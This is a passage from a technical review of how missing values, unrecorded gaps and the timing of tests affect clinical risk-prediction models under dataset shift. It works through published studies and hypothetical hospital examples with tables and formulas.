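Catoire and colleagues tested these expectations by simulating five missingness mechanisms, each with a continuous outcome and two inputs, one of which was sometimes missing. For each mechanism, they raised the share of missing values from 0 to 70% in steps of 0.1 percentage points and created a new pair of training and test sets of 1,000 patients at each step, 701 pairs in all. The MU and MC targets were the same under two mechanisms. Under the other three, the best possible MC prediction had a lower error than the best possible MU prediction, and both submodels and multiple imputation with indicators came very close to it. In one of these three, missingness did not depend on the missing value once the outcome and the other input were known, and multiple imputation without indicators came close to the best MU prediction. Under the remaining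 two, it matched neither target. The training and test sets in each pair always had the same mechanism, so the simulations did not test a shift.

Their application to real patients is harder to interpret. It covers 678 adults admitted to a trauma centre in Bordeaux after high-velocity accidents between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 147 (21.7%) had severe injuries. The inputs were age, altered mental status, a clotting disorder and hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen), and 254 patients had missing data for at least one of them. The investigators used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Submodels scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with indicators 0.299.

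Catoire and colleagues take the submodels' better score as a sign that the pattern of gaps helps prediction. But predicting a risk of 21.7% for every patient would have scored 0.170. The submodels barely improved on that, and their 95% confidence interval (0.147 to 0.183) includes it. The other two methods did much worse, and the model with indicators did worse than predicting 50% for everyone, which scores 0.25. Catoire and colleagues attribute this to the lack of interaction terms, but a logistic regression without them should still score close to a prediction of the average risk, so some other fault in the fitting or the prediction seems likely. Most of the submodels' advantage came from the 424 patients with complete records, who had no gaps to fill. For these patients, the submodels scored 0.129 and multiple imputation scored 0.229.

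The raw counts are better evidence that the gaps were informative. Staff had not recorded hypoxaemia status for 32.7% of the severely injured and 13.7% of the others. Severe injury was more than twice as common among patients without this entry (48 of 121, or 40%) as among those with it (99 of 557, or 18%). Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip the oxygen measurement when a patient looks stable, but that alone would have produced the opposite pattern. Perhaps staff had no time to record it for the worst injured. A developer can't safely guess whether a gap is a good or a bad sign. If the measurement became routine, as Catoire and colleagues imagine, this association between gaps and severity could disappear.

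Sun et al. (2024) studied informative gaps in a much larger dataset of 105,198 adult admissions to general wards at Duke University Hospital between 2014 and 2016. They predicted whether a patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. One of these events occurred in 4.7% of admissions. Doctors order seven of the model's twelve laboratory tests only when they see a need, and each of the seven was missing in about 90% of the 12-hour periods.

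| Test | Patients who deteriorated and had the test | Other patients who had the test |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pH | 52.9% | 11.8% |
| Lactate | 40.0% | 14.5% |
| Troponin | 19.1% | 10.4% |

Some of this difference may come from tests that doctors ordered once the patient was deteriorating, because the percentages include any test during the observed stay.

Sun et al. compared three kinds of model. Without laboratory tests, the AUROCs were 0.640 for logistic regression, 0.715 for a standard neural network and 0.732 for a network that reads a patient's data as a sequence. Adding the tests generally improved all three, by an amount that depended on how the investigators handled missing results. The sequence model did best when they marked missing results as missing, either with a learned code or by giving each test four categories (low, normal, high and unknown). The other two did best when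 the investigators carried the last result forward and filled the remaining gaps with a value from the middle of the normal range. All three did worst when the investigators imputed missing results from the other inputs, a method that assumes values are missing at random.

This ranking favours methods that exploit doctors' decisions, but the comparison was bound to suit them because Sun et al. randomly split patients from one hospital into training and test sets, so both sets reflected the same ordering habits. Filling a gap with a normal value means assuming that doctors skip a test when they expect a normal result. If a shortage forced the hospital to ration lactate tests, more patients with high lactate would go untested, and the model would treat their lactate as normal.

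*Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation that comes closer to testing a shift, although its design assumes that the missingness mechanism stays constant. The simulation covered 864 combinations of settings, each with 200 datasets of 10,000 patients. One of two inputs was missing in 10% to 75% of patients, and the outcome occurred in 10%. The investigators compared multiple imputation with regression imputation, with and without missingness indicators, and tested each model both on data with gaps and on complete data. Training a model on data with gaps and then testing it on complete data is in effect a test of a shift, since the input is now measured in every patient.

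Indicators made little difference except when missingness depended on the outcome. In that case, if values were still missing when the model was in use, an indicator made predictions better than they were with complete data, because missingness carried information about the outcome. If the data were complete by then, the indicator made predictions worse, and the predicted risks were too low on average. The direction is the same as in the anticoagulant example, where a complete drug history lowers the average prediction to 5.9%. Sisk and colleagues advise against indicators in this situation. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a simulation of repeated visits based on falls in older adults, found no overall benefit from indicators, but its imputation was so poor that 45% to 60% of the filled-in yes-or-no values were wrong.

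In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios in which the missingness mechanism could differ between the development data and the validation data, which represented the patients the model would serve. Each dataset had 100,000 patients. If clinicians will use a model only when every input is available, the best general choice was multiple imputation that included the outcome, in both development and validation. If they will use it with inputs missing, developers should handle missing data the same way at every stage. When the mechanism changed, refitting the imputation model to the validation data gave some protection but did not remove the bias.

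Few developers follow this advice. The developers of QRISK, a widely used model of cardiovascular risk, used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the tool fills gaps with averages when clinicians use it. A validation that relies on multiple imputation estimates how the model would perform if nothing were missing, so it doesn't show how the model performs for a patient whose cholesterol is unknown. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest building a separate model for each use. But handling missing data consistently can't correct for a change in who gets tested. A developer who used submodels at every stage would still have had the wrong predictions after the pharmacy link.

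### Gaps recorded as "no"

All these methods except filling gaps with "no" work only if the record shows where the gaps are. Lists of diagnoses, drugs and vaccinations often contain only positive entries, so a condition nobody looked for looks the same as one the patient does not have. Developers commonly treat both as absence. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction*, for example, specifies that a missing entry for a condition such as diabetes will count as no history of it.

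Treating people with no recorded vaccination as unvaccinated can introduce many errors. In the incomplete COVID-19 vaccination records that Zhou and colleagues studied, between 59% and 84% of those with no vaccination on file had been vaccinated, assuming the tested adults were typical of their region.

As with the unflagged patients at Hospitals A and B, treating a missing test result as negative causes concept shift even if results are missing at random. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have an infection. The risk of the outcome is 30% for those 200 and 5% for the other 800, so the expected number of outcomes is 60 + 40 = 100. The hospital tests a random quarter of all patients with a perfectly accurate test, and later tests a random three-quarters.

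| What the record holds | Share of patients, quarter tested | Risk, quarter tested | Share of patients, three-quarters tested | Risk, three-quarters tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gaps marked** | | | | |
| Positive | 5% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Negative | 20% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Not tested | 75% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| **Gaps recorded as negative** | | | | |
| Positive | 5% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Negative or not tested | 95% | 8.9% | 85% | 6.5% |

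If the record marks missing tests, only the share of patients in each category changes, which is covariate shift. If it instead shows untested patients as negative, the 950 patients recorded as negative at first include 150 with an infection. The expected number of outcomes among the 950 is 150 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.05 = 85, a risk of 8.9%. After testing expands, only 50 of the 850 patients recorded as negative have an infection, and the expected number of outcomes is 15 + 40 = 55, a risk of 6.5%. A model from the first period would now overstate the risk for the 85% of patients recorded as negative.

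A fitted model may predict less accurately after the shift even when visible, random gaps cause only covariate shift, as in the first half of the table. A linear model that only approximates the true risks may fit worst for the kinds of record that become common, and it may need reweighting or refitting.

### When an unadapted linear model fails

Zhou and colleagues assume that hidden gaps follow *underreporting completely at random*, meaning each input becomes zero with a fixed probability, regardless of the patient's other values or outcome. These probabilities differ between the source, where the developer has outcome data, and the target, where the model will be used. Two constructed examples show how badly a linear model can perform at the target without adaptation.

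In the first, two inputs are copies of the same quantity, as when a hospital enters a diagnosis in both a billing file and a problem list. The outcome is that quantity plus random noise, and everything has an average of zero. At the source, the first copy is missing with probability 1 − ε and the second with probability ε, where ε is small. The best linear weights at the source are ε/(1 − ε + ε²) for the first copy and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + ε²) for the second. If ε is 0.01, these are about 0.01 and 1.00, so the model relies almost entirely on the second copy. At the target the probabilities are swapped, and the second copy is missing 99% of the time. The model then predicts roughly zero for nearly everyone, even though the first copy is almost always present and contains the same information. As ε approaches 0, the model's squared error at the target approaches the variance of the outcome, which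 is the error from predicting the average for every patient.

Missing data harms the predictions more in the second example. Let X₁ be a standard normal variable, and let X₂ = −3X₁ + u and Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + v, where u and v are independent standard normal noise. Nothing is missing from the source data, so the best model there is 3X₁ + X₂, with a mean squared error of 1. In the target data, X₁ is never recorded and always appears as zero, so the model's prediction becomes X₂ alone. Its error is then 3X₁ + v, and its mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10.

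But Y equals u + v, because the two X₁ terms cancel, and its variance is 2. The unadapted model's mean squared error is therefore five times that of predicting the average for everyone. The model used X₁ to offset the part of X₂ unrelated to the outcome, and without X₁ that part remains in the prediction. The best linear model for the target gives X₂ a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that other coefficients can make this error ratio arbitrarily large.

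### A correction from the rates of nonzero values

A natural remedy would be to estimate how much is missing in each place, but the data do not reveal this. If 25% of patients have a positive entry, the true rate may be 25% with nothing missing, or 50% with half the entries missing. Zhou and colleagues found that the correction needs only a ratio. Gaps create false zeros but never false positives, so if a share q of patients truly have a nonzero value and a share m of values goes missing, the record shows nonzero values for (1 − m)q of patients. When q is the same at source and target, it cancels:

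ρ = (share of nonzero values at the target) / (share at the source) = (1 − m_target) / (1 − m_source)

Random loss weakens the recorded association between an input and the outcome in proportion to the share lost, so multiplying the source association by ρ gives the association at the target. In matrix form, the best linear weights for the target are

β_target = E[X_targetᵀ X_target]⁻¹ (ρ ⊙ E[X_sourceᵀ Y])

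where X_source and X_target are the recorded inputs and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first factor needs only the inputs at the target, and the second comes from the source, so the developer doesn't need any outcomes from the target. (The main text of the paper prints 1 − ρ in place of ρ, but the derivation in its appendix gives ρ.)

In the infection example, positive results rise from 5% to 15% of patients, so the correction uses ρ = 3. In the first period, the expected number of patients with both a positive result and the outcome is 50 × 0.30 = 15, and multiplying by 3 gives 45 for the second period. The total number of outcomes is still 100, which leaves 55 among the 850 patients recorded as negative, a risk of 6.5%. This matches the value in the table, and the calculation used no outcomes from the second period.

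A second method works with any kind of model if the target records less of every input than the source does. The developer deletes a random share 1 − ρ of the recorded values from the source data and fits the model to what remains. If testing fell from three-quarters of patients to one-quarter, the developer would delete two-thirds of the positive results. The method doesn't work if the target records more of any input, because the developer can't restore values that were never recorded.

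In simulated versions of the two linear examples, the unadapted model's squared error was 1.26 and 1.10 times the variance of the outcome. The correction lowered this to 0.19 and 0.21, almost matching a model trained on target outcomes (0.18 and 0.21). The gains were much smaller when Zhou and colleagues took inputs from public datasets and simulated the outcomes and the gaps. With bank customers' data, for example, the figure fell from 0.48 to 0.44. In the example with two copies, an unadapted model built from decision trees did not need the correction. It did as well as one trained on target outcomes, probably because it could use whichever copy was not zero.

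With real outcomes and real gaps, the correction made predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours at two hospitals in the eICU database, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. When they applied a linear model from the second hospital to patients at the first, its AUROC was 0.593 without the correction and 0.540 with it, and its mean squared error rose from 0.143 to 0.439. Predicting the average risk for everyone gave a mean squared error of 0.089. Results were similar when they applied a model from the first hospital to the second.

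Zhou and colleagues give two likely reasons. The hospitals probably had different patients, so q differed, and doctors choose tests according to a patient's condition, so the gaps were not random. They expect the method to be more useful after a sudden clerical change at one institution, such as a new vaccination question on an intake form, because the patients would be much the same before and after. The gaps might still not be random, since people whose vaccinations were already on file may have been the provider's most frequent users and less healthy than people vaccinated at a stadium.

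## The timing of tests and visits

A test result in the record can be out of date. A model that predicts at noon may have to use a result from blood drawn at dawn or the day before, depending on the hospital's schedule. If the schedule changes, the same recorded value can imply a different risk, even if staff run the same tests on the same patients.

Suppose that creatinine rises by 0.02 mg/dL an hour in a patient whose kidneys are failing, and that the latest result is 1.4 mg/dL. The present level is about 1.52 if the result is 6 hours old and 1.88 if it is 24 hours old. A model that receives only the latest value gets 1.4 in both cases. If the developer's hospital tested such patients every 6 hours, and the model predicted just before each new test, it would learn to match a result of 1.4 with the risk of patients whose present level is 1.52. At a hospital that tests once a day, it would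 assign the same risk to patients whose present level is 1.88.

The error reverses for patients who are recovering. If creatinine falls at the same rate, a patient with a result of 1.4 will be at about 1.28 after 6 hours and 0.92 after 24. In a hospital with similar numbers of worsening and recovering patients, the average prediction might still be about right, even though the model understates the risk for those who are getting worse and overstates it for those who are getting better.

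### What common methods assume about a gap

The simplest method is to *carry the last value forward* until a new one arrives, which assumes that nothing has changed since the test. This is more plausible where doctors repeat a test whenever they suspect a change, because an old result then suggests that nobody was worried. It is less plausible where the laboratory is short of staff, because a test may not be repeated even when a doctor is worried.

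*Resampling* puts the record on a regular time grid. *A Survey on Principles, Models and Methods for Learning from Irregularly Sampled Time Series* describes the procedure and its main trade-off.

As this 2020 survey explains, the developer divides time into equal windows, combines the results within each window, and marks windows without results as missing. Wider windows leave fewer gaps but merge more results. Over two days, a creatinine test every 12 hours fills 4 of the 48 hourly windows. It would fill all four 12-hour windows, but each of those windows would also combine 12 hourly heart rates into one number.

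*Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) compares windows of 3, 6, 9 and 12 hours in otherwise identical models. It attributes the drawbacks of 3-hour windows to each window containing few events, which makes the model's summary of the patient noisier, especially for infrequent tests. The best width therefore depends on how often staff measured patients in the development data. If nurses who took vital signs every hour switch to every four hours, three-quarters of the hourly windows become empty, and most of the model's input comes from the rule that fills them.

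Merging results also discards their order. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin and identified glucose measurements that were followed by a change in the insulin rate. They then resampled the records into windows of one to four hours and paired each treatment with measurements from the window before it, a recommended safeguard against mistaking a treatment's effects for its causes. But when a measurement and the response to it fall in the same window, this pairing makes the response appear to come first. That happened to more than 70% of the measurements and their responses, and more often in wider windows. Averaging also hid many episodes of high or low glucose. For example, a low reading of 50 mg/dL and a high one of 190 average to a normal 120.

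Frost and colleagues studied models that choose treatments rather than predict risk, but their results are also relevant to how developers test models. They trained the models on data from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, then let the models treat those patients at irregular intervals. Models trained on data resampled into four-hour windows did worse than the treatment policy that had generated the data. Yet evaluation on the resampled data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. The evaluation could not reveal the distortion in the training data because the test data contained the same distortion.

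Even a summary of measured values can depend on how often they are taken. Suppose a patient's blood pressure fluctuates around 80 mmHg with a standard deviation of 10, and that successive readings are independent. The lowest of 4 readings in a day will be about 70 on average, and the lowest of 24 will be about 60. A model that uses the day's lowest pressure would therefore predict a higher risk for the same patient if the hospital moved from 4 readings a day to hourly readings. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, a study of an early-warning score based on vital signs, suggests that sampling rates may affect the score less when it uses median values than when it uses the worst values.

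No method can restore an event that nobody recorded. *EHR Sampling Interval Bias Detection and Burden of Blood Pressure Excursions*, a single-centre study of children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, concludes that charting less often than every five minutes is very likely to miss critical events. It suggests that this explains why some models failed at other hospitals, which is plausible but was not tested in the study.

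### Adding the age of a result

A developer can also give the model the time since the last test as an input. In the creatinine example, the model could then learn to interpret a value of 1.4 differently after 24 hours than after 6. But the interval also reflects how concerned the doctors were, which can have the opposite implication for the patient's risk.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients had a last creatinine of 1.4, and 20 of them have failing kidneys while 80 are stable. At one hospital, doctors repeat the test every 6 hours in 90% of the failing patients and 10% of the stable ones, and once a day in the rest. Just before the next test is due, the 26 patients with a 6-hour-old result include 18 with failing kidneys, and their average creatinine is now 1.48. The 74 patients with a 24-hour-old result include only 2 with failing kidneys, and their average is now 1.41, so an older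 result is a good sign at this hospital.

Now suppose another hospital tests all 100 patients once a day. Among those with a 24-hour-old result, 20% have failing kidneys instead of 2.7%, and the average creatinine is 1.50. A model from the first hospital would treat the long interval as a sign of lower risk, although here it only reflects the daily testing schedule. The age of the result helps the model correct for staleness, but the model also learns the testing habits of the hospital that supplied the data.

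### GRU-D and the decay of old information

Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, proposed a method that makes old results count for less. Their model, GRU-D, is a neural network that reads a record step by step and keeps a running summary of the patient, called the hidden state. For an input that was last measured δ hours ago, the network calculates a decay factor:

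γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

It learns w and b from the training data, separately for each input. The factor lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the last value keeps:

filled value = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average value

If γ is 1, the formula carries the last value forward. As γ approaches 0, the filled value approaches the average over the training data. A similar factor shrinks the hidden state, so older information about the patient as a whole can fade too. The network also receives indicators of which values are missing.

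Che and colleagues justify the decay by arguing that the body tends to bring measurements back to normal and that old measurements matter less for prediction. The return to normal is a reasonable assumption for a brief rise in heart rate, but it is wrong for creatinine when the kidneys are failing, because the level moves further from normal as the last result ages. The table shows what each method would supply in the earlier example if average creatinine were 1.0 and the last value lost half its weight in 24 hours (b = 0 and w = 0.029 per hour).

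| Method | Input when the result is 6 hours old | Input when it is 24 hours old | Assumption about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with the average | 1.00 | 1.00 | The old result no longer matters |
| Carry the last value forward | 1.40 | 1.40 | Nothing has changed |
| Last value and its age | 1.40 and 6 hours | 1.40 and 24 hours | A result of that age implies the same risk as in the training data |
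| GRU-D's filled value | 1.34 | 1.20 | The patient has moved back towards the average |
| *True level in a failing kidney* | *1.52* | *1.88* | |

The rest of the network can partly compensate, since it also has the missingness indicators and the hidden state. It could learn, for instance, that a filled value of 1.20 is a bad sign in a patient with certain other results, but it would learn this from patients tested on the training data's schedule.

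GRU-D predicted better than simpler networks on the data for which Che and colleagues built it. Its AUROC for predicting in-hospital death in MIMIC-III was 0.853. A similar network scored 0.838 with missingness indicators and the time since each test, 0.825 with gaps filled by the last value, and 0.819 with gaps filled by averages. On a second set of intensive-care records, GRU-D scored 0.842 and the other three scored between 0.816 and 0.820. These results come from cross-validation within each dataset, so they do not show how well GRU-D predicts after a change in the testing schedule.

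### Changing only the schedule

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, designed an experiment in which only the pattern of measurement changes. They used complete 2.56-second recordings of people's movements, from which a model has to identify which of six activities the person was doing. They trained a neural network on recordings reduced to 20% of their measurements, taken at the same randomly chosen times in all six channels, and then tested it on other patterns with the same total number of measurements.

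Accuracy was 79.9% when the test pattern matched the training pattern and 81.0% when the measurements were evenly spaced. It fell to 68.9% when each channel was measured at its own times, and to between 61.1% and 67.3% when the measurements clustered in one part of the recording. It was lowest, at about 54%, when some channels had more measurements than others. GRU-D and several other kinds of network also generally lost accuracy as the share of test recordings with a new pattern grew, so methods designed for irregular data did not avoid the problem.

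In one of the two tests where channels had unequal numbers of measurements, most of the ordinary network's loss of accuracy came from a mismatch with its training data. Kim and colleagues also trained a network on many randomly altered versions of each recording, with an objective that emphasised the version it handled worst. That network reached 74.9% accuracy in the same test, compared with 54.1% for the ordinary one, so the recordings still contained enough information for roughly 75% accuracy. Some patterns may nevertheless contain less useful information than others, even with the same number of measurements.

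In another experiment, they gave each activity its own measurement pattern in 90% of the training recordings. The ordinary network then identified 94.0% of activities when the pattern matched the activity, but only 42.6% when the pattern was that of a different activity. It had learned to rely on the pattern even though the movement data were available. A clinical model could similarly learn to rely on when doctors schedule measurements. In eICU, Kim and colleagues predicted deaths from the pattern of measurement alone, but did much less well in a region that had supplied no training data.

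### Visits months apart

Irregular timing can harm predictions even when it contains no information about who is ill. *Multi-Objective Composite Longitudinal Biomarker Scores for Improved Cancer Risk Assessment* (Sarkar, Kenney and colleagues, 2026) studies blood markers that rise in the months or years before a cancer diagnosis. An existing method compares each new value with the level expected from the person's earlier values and flags an unusually large rise. It treats a rise the same whether the previous visit was three months or two years ago, although healthy people's markers also drift over time.

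Their improved method lets the uncertainty grow with the gap. In one version, the variance of a healthy person's new value around its prediction is

S = σ²(1 − e^(−2λΔ))

where Δ is the time since the previous visit, λ controls how quickly the influence of old values fades, and σ² is the variance after a very long gap. (This leaves out the uncertainty in estimating the person's own baseline.) The method divides the difference between the observed and predicted values by √S. For example, if λ is 0.1 per month, a rise of 1.2σ gives a score of 1.79 after 3 months and 1.20 after 24 months. With a threshold of 1.645, which 5% of healthy visits would exceed, only the rise over 3 months would raise an alarm.

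Sarkar and colleagues simulated people with eight visits each, separated by gaps of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. They drew the gaps in the same way for people with and without cancer. With the threshold set so that 95% of healthy visits raised no alarm, the method that accounted for the gaps detected 89.2% of cancers, while the method that ignored them detected 27.5%.

This comparison overstates the effect of irregular gaps because the better method also estimated a separate trend for each person, and the other did not. With evenly spaced visits, the sensitivities were already 0.846 and 0.529, a difference of 0.317. The difference with irregular visits was 0.617, which suggests that irregular spacing accounted for about half of it. This estimate is uncertain because the irregular schedules may also have lasted longer, which would have given healthy people's markers more time to drift and hurt a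 method without personal trends.

The gain was much smaller in blood samples from a lung cancer screening trial. Both methods used the same four markers at 95% specificity. Among 99 people with cancer at centres that had not supplied training data, the new method detected 48 and the old one detected 43. The new method also weighted the markers differently, so the five extra detections may be unrelated to timing. The trial scheduled blood draws every year, which left little irregularity to correct.

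### Trends and observation features in intensive care

In a hospital, the timing of measurements reflects both routine and concern, so a model may gain or lose from using it. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested this by adding information in stages. All the models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. The main comparison used three sets of inputs, each of which contained the one before:

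- *R1* had 42 inputs, mostly the latest measured values.
- *R2* added summaries of how severe, variable and persistent the abnormalities were, for a total of 326.
- *R3* added observation features, such as the frequency and timing of measurements, for a total of 510.

The training data came from 7,762 patients in the part of MIMIC-III recorded with the MetaVision system. Pike tested the models, without refitting them, on 21,682 later patients at the same Boston hospital and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. The models tested on eICU used slightly fewer inputs because some variables, such as ventilation status, lacked comparable definitions.

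The main measure was log loss. In the eICU test data, 12.3% of patients died, so predicting that risk for everyone would give a log loss of about 0.373. Log loss was 0.309 for the R1 model, 0.294 for R2 and 0.295 for R3. The table gives the effect of adding each kind of information, and a negative difference means better predictions.

| Training data | Test data | Information added | Difference in log loss | 95% interval |
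|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaVision | Later Boston patients | Trends and severity (R2 − R1) | −0.01355 | −0.01551 to −0.01153 |
| MetaVision | Later Boston patients | Observation features (R3 − R2) | −0.00564 | −0.00709 to −0.00415 |
| MetaVision | eICU | Trends and severity (R2 − R1) | −0.01446 | −0.01701 to −0.01202 |
| MetaVision | eICU | Observation features (R3 − R2) | +0.00106 | −0.00087 to +0.00355 |
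| eICU | Other eICU hospitals | Observation features (R3 − R2) | −0.00402 | −0.00517 to −0.00283 |

Trends and severity helped about as much in eICU as in Boston. Observation features helped in Boston but gave no clear benefit in eICU. When every eICU hospital counted equally, they made predictions worse (+0.00341, interval +0.00039 to +0.00644), and R3 beat R2 in 48% of the hospitals. The result also depended on which MetaVision patients were in the training data. When Pike refitted the models on 30 resamples of that data, R2 beat R1 in eICU all 30 times, but R3 beat R2 only 11 times.

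Observation features were still useful within eICU, so the failure was one of transfer. They also helped in the reverse direction, where models trained on eICU had a lower log loss with R3 than with R2, by 0.00541 in MetaVision patients and 0.00381 in the later Boston patients. The advantage remained when Pike reduced the eICU training data to 7,762 patients (0.00844 and 0.00202), so it did not depend on a larger sample. Adding the later Boston patients to the MetaVision training data had no clear benefit in eICU.

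A likely explanation is that a model trained on data from many hospitals learns from many schedules, so it relies less on what a particular interval means at any one hospital. Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which varied training patterns made a network more robust, supports this. But Pike cautions that eICU and the Boston data also differ in their patients, clinical practices and variable definitions, so the comparison can't show that the variety of schedules was responsible.

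### The same number of measurements at different times

To study timing more directly, Pike deleted measurements from the eICU test records, recalculated all the inputs and applied the MetaVision models unchanged. In one set of experiments, Pike kept about 25% of each patient's measurements and either chose them at random, took mostly the most recent ones, or spread them across the 48 hours. The number kept was the same each time, so it could not explain differences in performance.

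Spreading the measurements out reduced log loss by 0.00721 for R2 and 0.04324 for R3, compared with choosing them at random. The reduction for R3 is more than half of that model's improvement, on complete records, over predicting the average risk for everyone. Keeping recent measurements also helped R3 more than R2, by 0.04875. In a separate test, removing the last 12 hours of measurements increased log loss by 0.00708 for R2 and 0.03170 for R3, compared with removing the same number at random.

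Random deletion probably hurt R3 so much because it creates gaps that were rare in the training data. Suppose deletion leaves 12 of a patient's 48 hourly heart-rate readings. If the 12 are evenly spaced, the latest is less than four hours old, but if they are chosen at random, there is about a 16% chance that the latest is at least six hours old. A model trained on hourly readings might treat a six-hour gap as a sign that the patient had left the unit or that staff had stopped monitoring. R2 has no inputs that describe the gap, so it just uses the older value.

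Deleting a measurement also removes information about the patient's body, so these tests do not isolate timing completely. For example, twelve readings spread over two days can show a trend that twelve readings from the last half-day may miss. R2 and R3 lost the same measurements, and R3 had all of R2's inputs, so lost physiological information alone is unlikely to explain why R3's performance fell so much more. The comparison isn't a perfect control, because adding observation features can also change how a model uses its other inputs.

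### Adapting a model to sparser records

In another set of tests, Pike trained models on complete eICU records and tested them at other eICU hospitals after randomly deleting measurements. On complete records, R3 beat R2 by 0.00402. With half the measurements left, the advantage almost disappeared, and with a quarter left, R3 did worse than R2.

One remedy is *recalibration*, which keeps the model but rescales its predictions. With p as the original risk, the new risk p′ satisfies

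log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

where a and b come from patients with known outcomes. The table shows the difference between R3 and R2 before and after recalibration on records with the same kind of deletion.

| Measurements in the test records | R3 − R2 without adaptation | R3 − R2 after recalibration | 95% interval after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 50% | −0.00067 | −0.00228 | −0.00340 to −0.00104 |
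| Random 25% | +0.00497 | −0.00021 | −0.00101 to +0.00061 |
| All except the last 12 hours | +0.01795 | +0.00778 | +0.00564 to +0.00991 |

Recalibration restored a clear advantage for R3 only when half the measurements remained. Without the last 12 hours of data, R3 was still worse than R2, probably because rescaling can't change how a model ranks patients.

Retraining on equally sparse records worked better. R3's advantage returned to 0.00375 with half the measurements and 0.00413 with a quarter, about the same as on complete records. The observation features were therefore still informative after random deletion, but the original model no longer used them correctly. Like the deletion method of Zhou and colleagues, retraining fits the model to one level of completeness, so the model predicts less well if the hospital later returns to its old schedule. On complete records, the retrained R3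 model's log loss was 0.00354 higher after training on half the measurements and 0.01753 higher after training on a quarter.

*Blending* combines the predictions of two models. Pike used 10,909 eICU patients to find the best combination of the MetaVision R2 and R3 models. The blend beat recalibration of R3 alone by 0.00301 on complete records, 0.00638 with half the measurements and 0.00929 with a quarter. The weight on R3 fell from 0.498 to 0.257 and then to 0.091, so R3, the model with observation features, contributed little when records were very sparse. The gains may be somewhat smaller at a new hospital, because the patients used to fit the blend and those used to test it could come from the same hospitals.

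### How deletion differs from a change in monitoring

Random deletion is equally likely to remove any measurement, but clinicians measure some patients more often than others. In *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, patients who went on to have a code blue, an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, were measured about 2.5 times as often as other patients. Suppose that sicker patients have 25 readings a day and others have 10. Deleting half at random leaves the sicker patients with 12 or 13 and the others with 5. A model that uses the number of readings would then treat a sicker patient much like a well patient in its training data. But sicker patients would still have about 2.5 times as many readings as the others, so lower thresholds or recalibration could recover much of the information.

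A real change in monitoring could alter that ratio. If the hospital fixed the schedule at 10 readings a day for every patient, the count would no longer distinguish the two groups, and neither recalibration nor retraining could make it informative again. If a nursing shortage led staff to skip readings mainly for patients who looked well, the ratio would rise above 2.5, and a high count would become a stronger sign of illness. The thinning tests cover neither case, so R3's recovery after retraining does not show that it would recover from a new monitoring policy.

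Pike acknowledges that the deletions may not reflect actual practice, and suggests comparing hospitals with documented differences in monitoring. This would use schedules that staff had followed instead of simulated ones, though the hospitals' patients would probably differ too. The study also included only patients who were still in intensive care after 48 hours. On a general ward, where hours can pass between routine checks, a six-hour interval might not be a cause for concern.

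## When testing defines the outcome, and when the model changes testing

In the examples so far, the outcome did not depend on what the hospital tested, as is true of death. But many models predict a diagnosis, which enters the record only if someone looks for it. A change in testing can then alter both the model's inputs and the outcomes that developers use to fit and evaluate it.

### Diagnoses that need a test

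Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury largely from a rise in creatinine, such as an increase of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. Detecting a rise requires at least two results, so the injury goes undiagnosed if a patient's creatinine rises and falls again between tests.

Two hypothetical hospitals each have 1,000 patients whose normal creatinine is known. At each hospital, creatinine rises above the diagnostic threshold for kidney injury in 100 patients, and stays there for 24 hours in 60 of them and 72 hours in the other 40. The first hospital tests everyone every 24 hours and finds all 100 cases. The second tests every 72 hours and finds all 40 of the longer cases but only about a third of the shorter ones, for a total of about 60. The recorded rate of kidney injury is therefore 10% at the first hospital and about 6% at the second, although their patients are identical.

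A model that correctly predicts an average risk of 10% would appear to overstate the risk at the second hospital by two-thirds. If that hospital recalibrated the model to its own records, the average prediction would fall to 6%, and the model would underestimate the true risk.

A sepsis label depends on several decisions about testing and treatment. The current criteria, Sepsis-3, require a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in an organ failure score, which staff calculate partly from laboratory results. Researchers usually infer suspicion from an order for a culture together with antibiotics. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applies a model built on MIMIC-IV to intensive-care patients in Berlin, whose data did not include cultures. The investigators therefore counted an infection as suspected if a patient received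 antibiotics for at least three days. Of the 3,730 septic stays in their MIMIC-IV data, 2,760 would have met that rule. The model's AUROC was 0.84 in MIMIC-IV and 0.67 in Berlin, and the change of label may explain some of the difference.

For a test that gives no false positives, the risk that a model learns from the records is a product:

P(recorded outcome | inputs) = P(true outcome | inputs) × P(recorded | true outcome, inputs)

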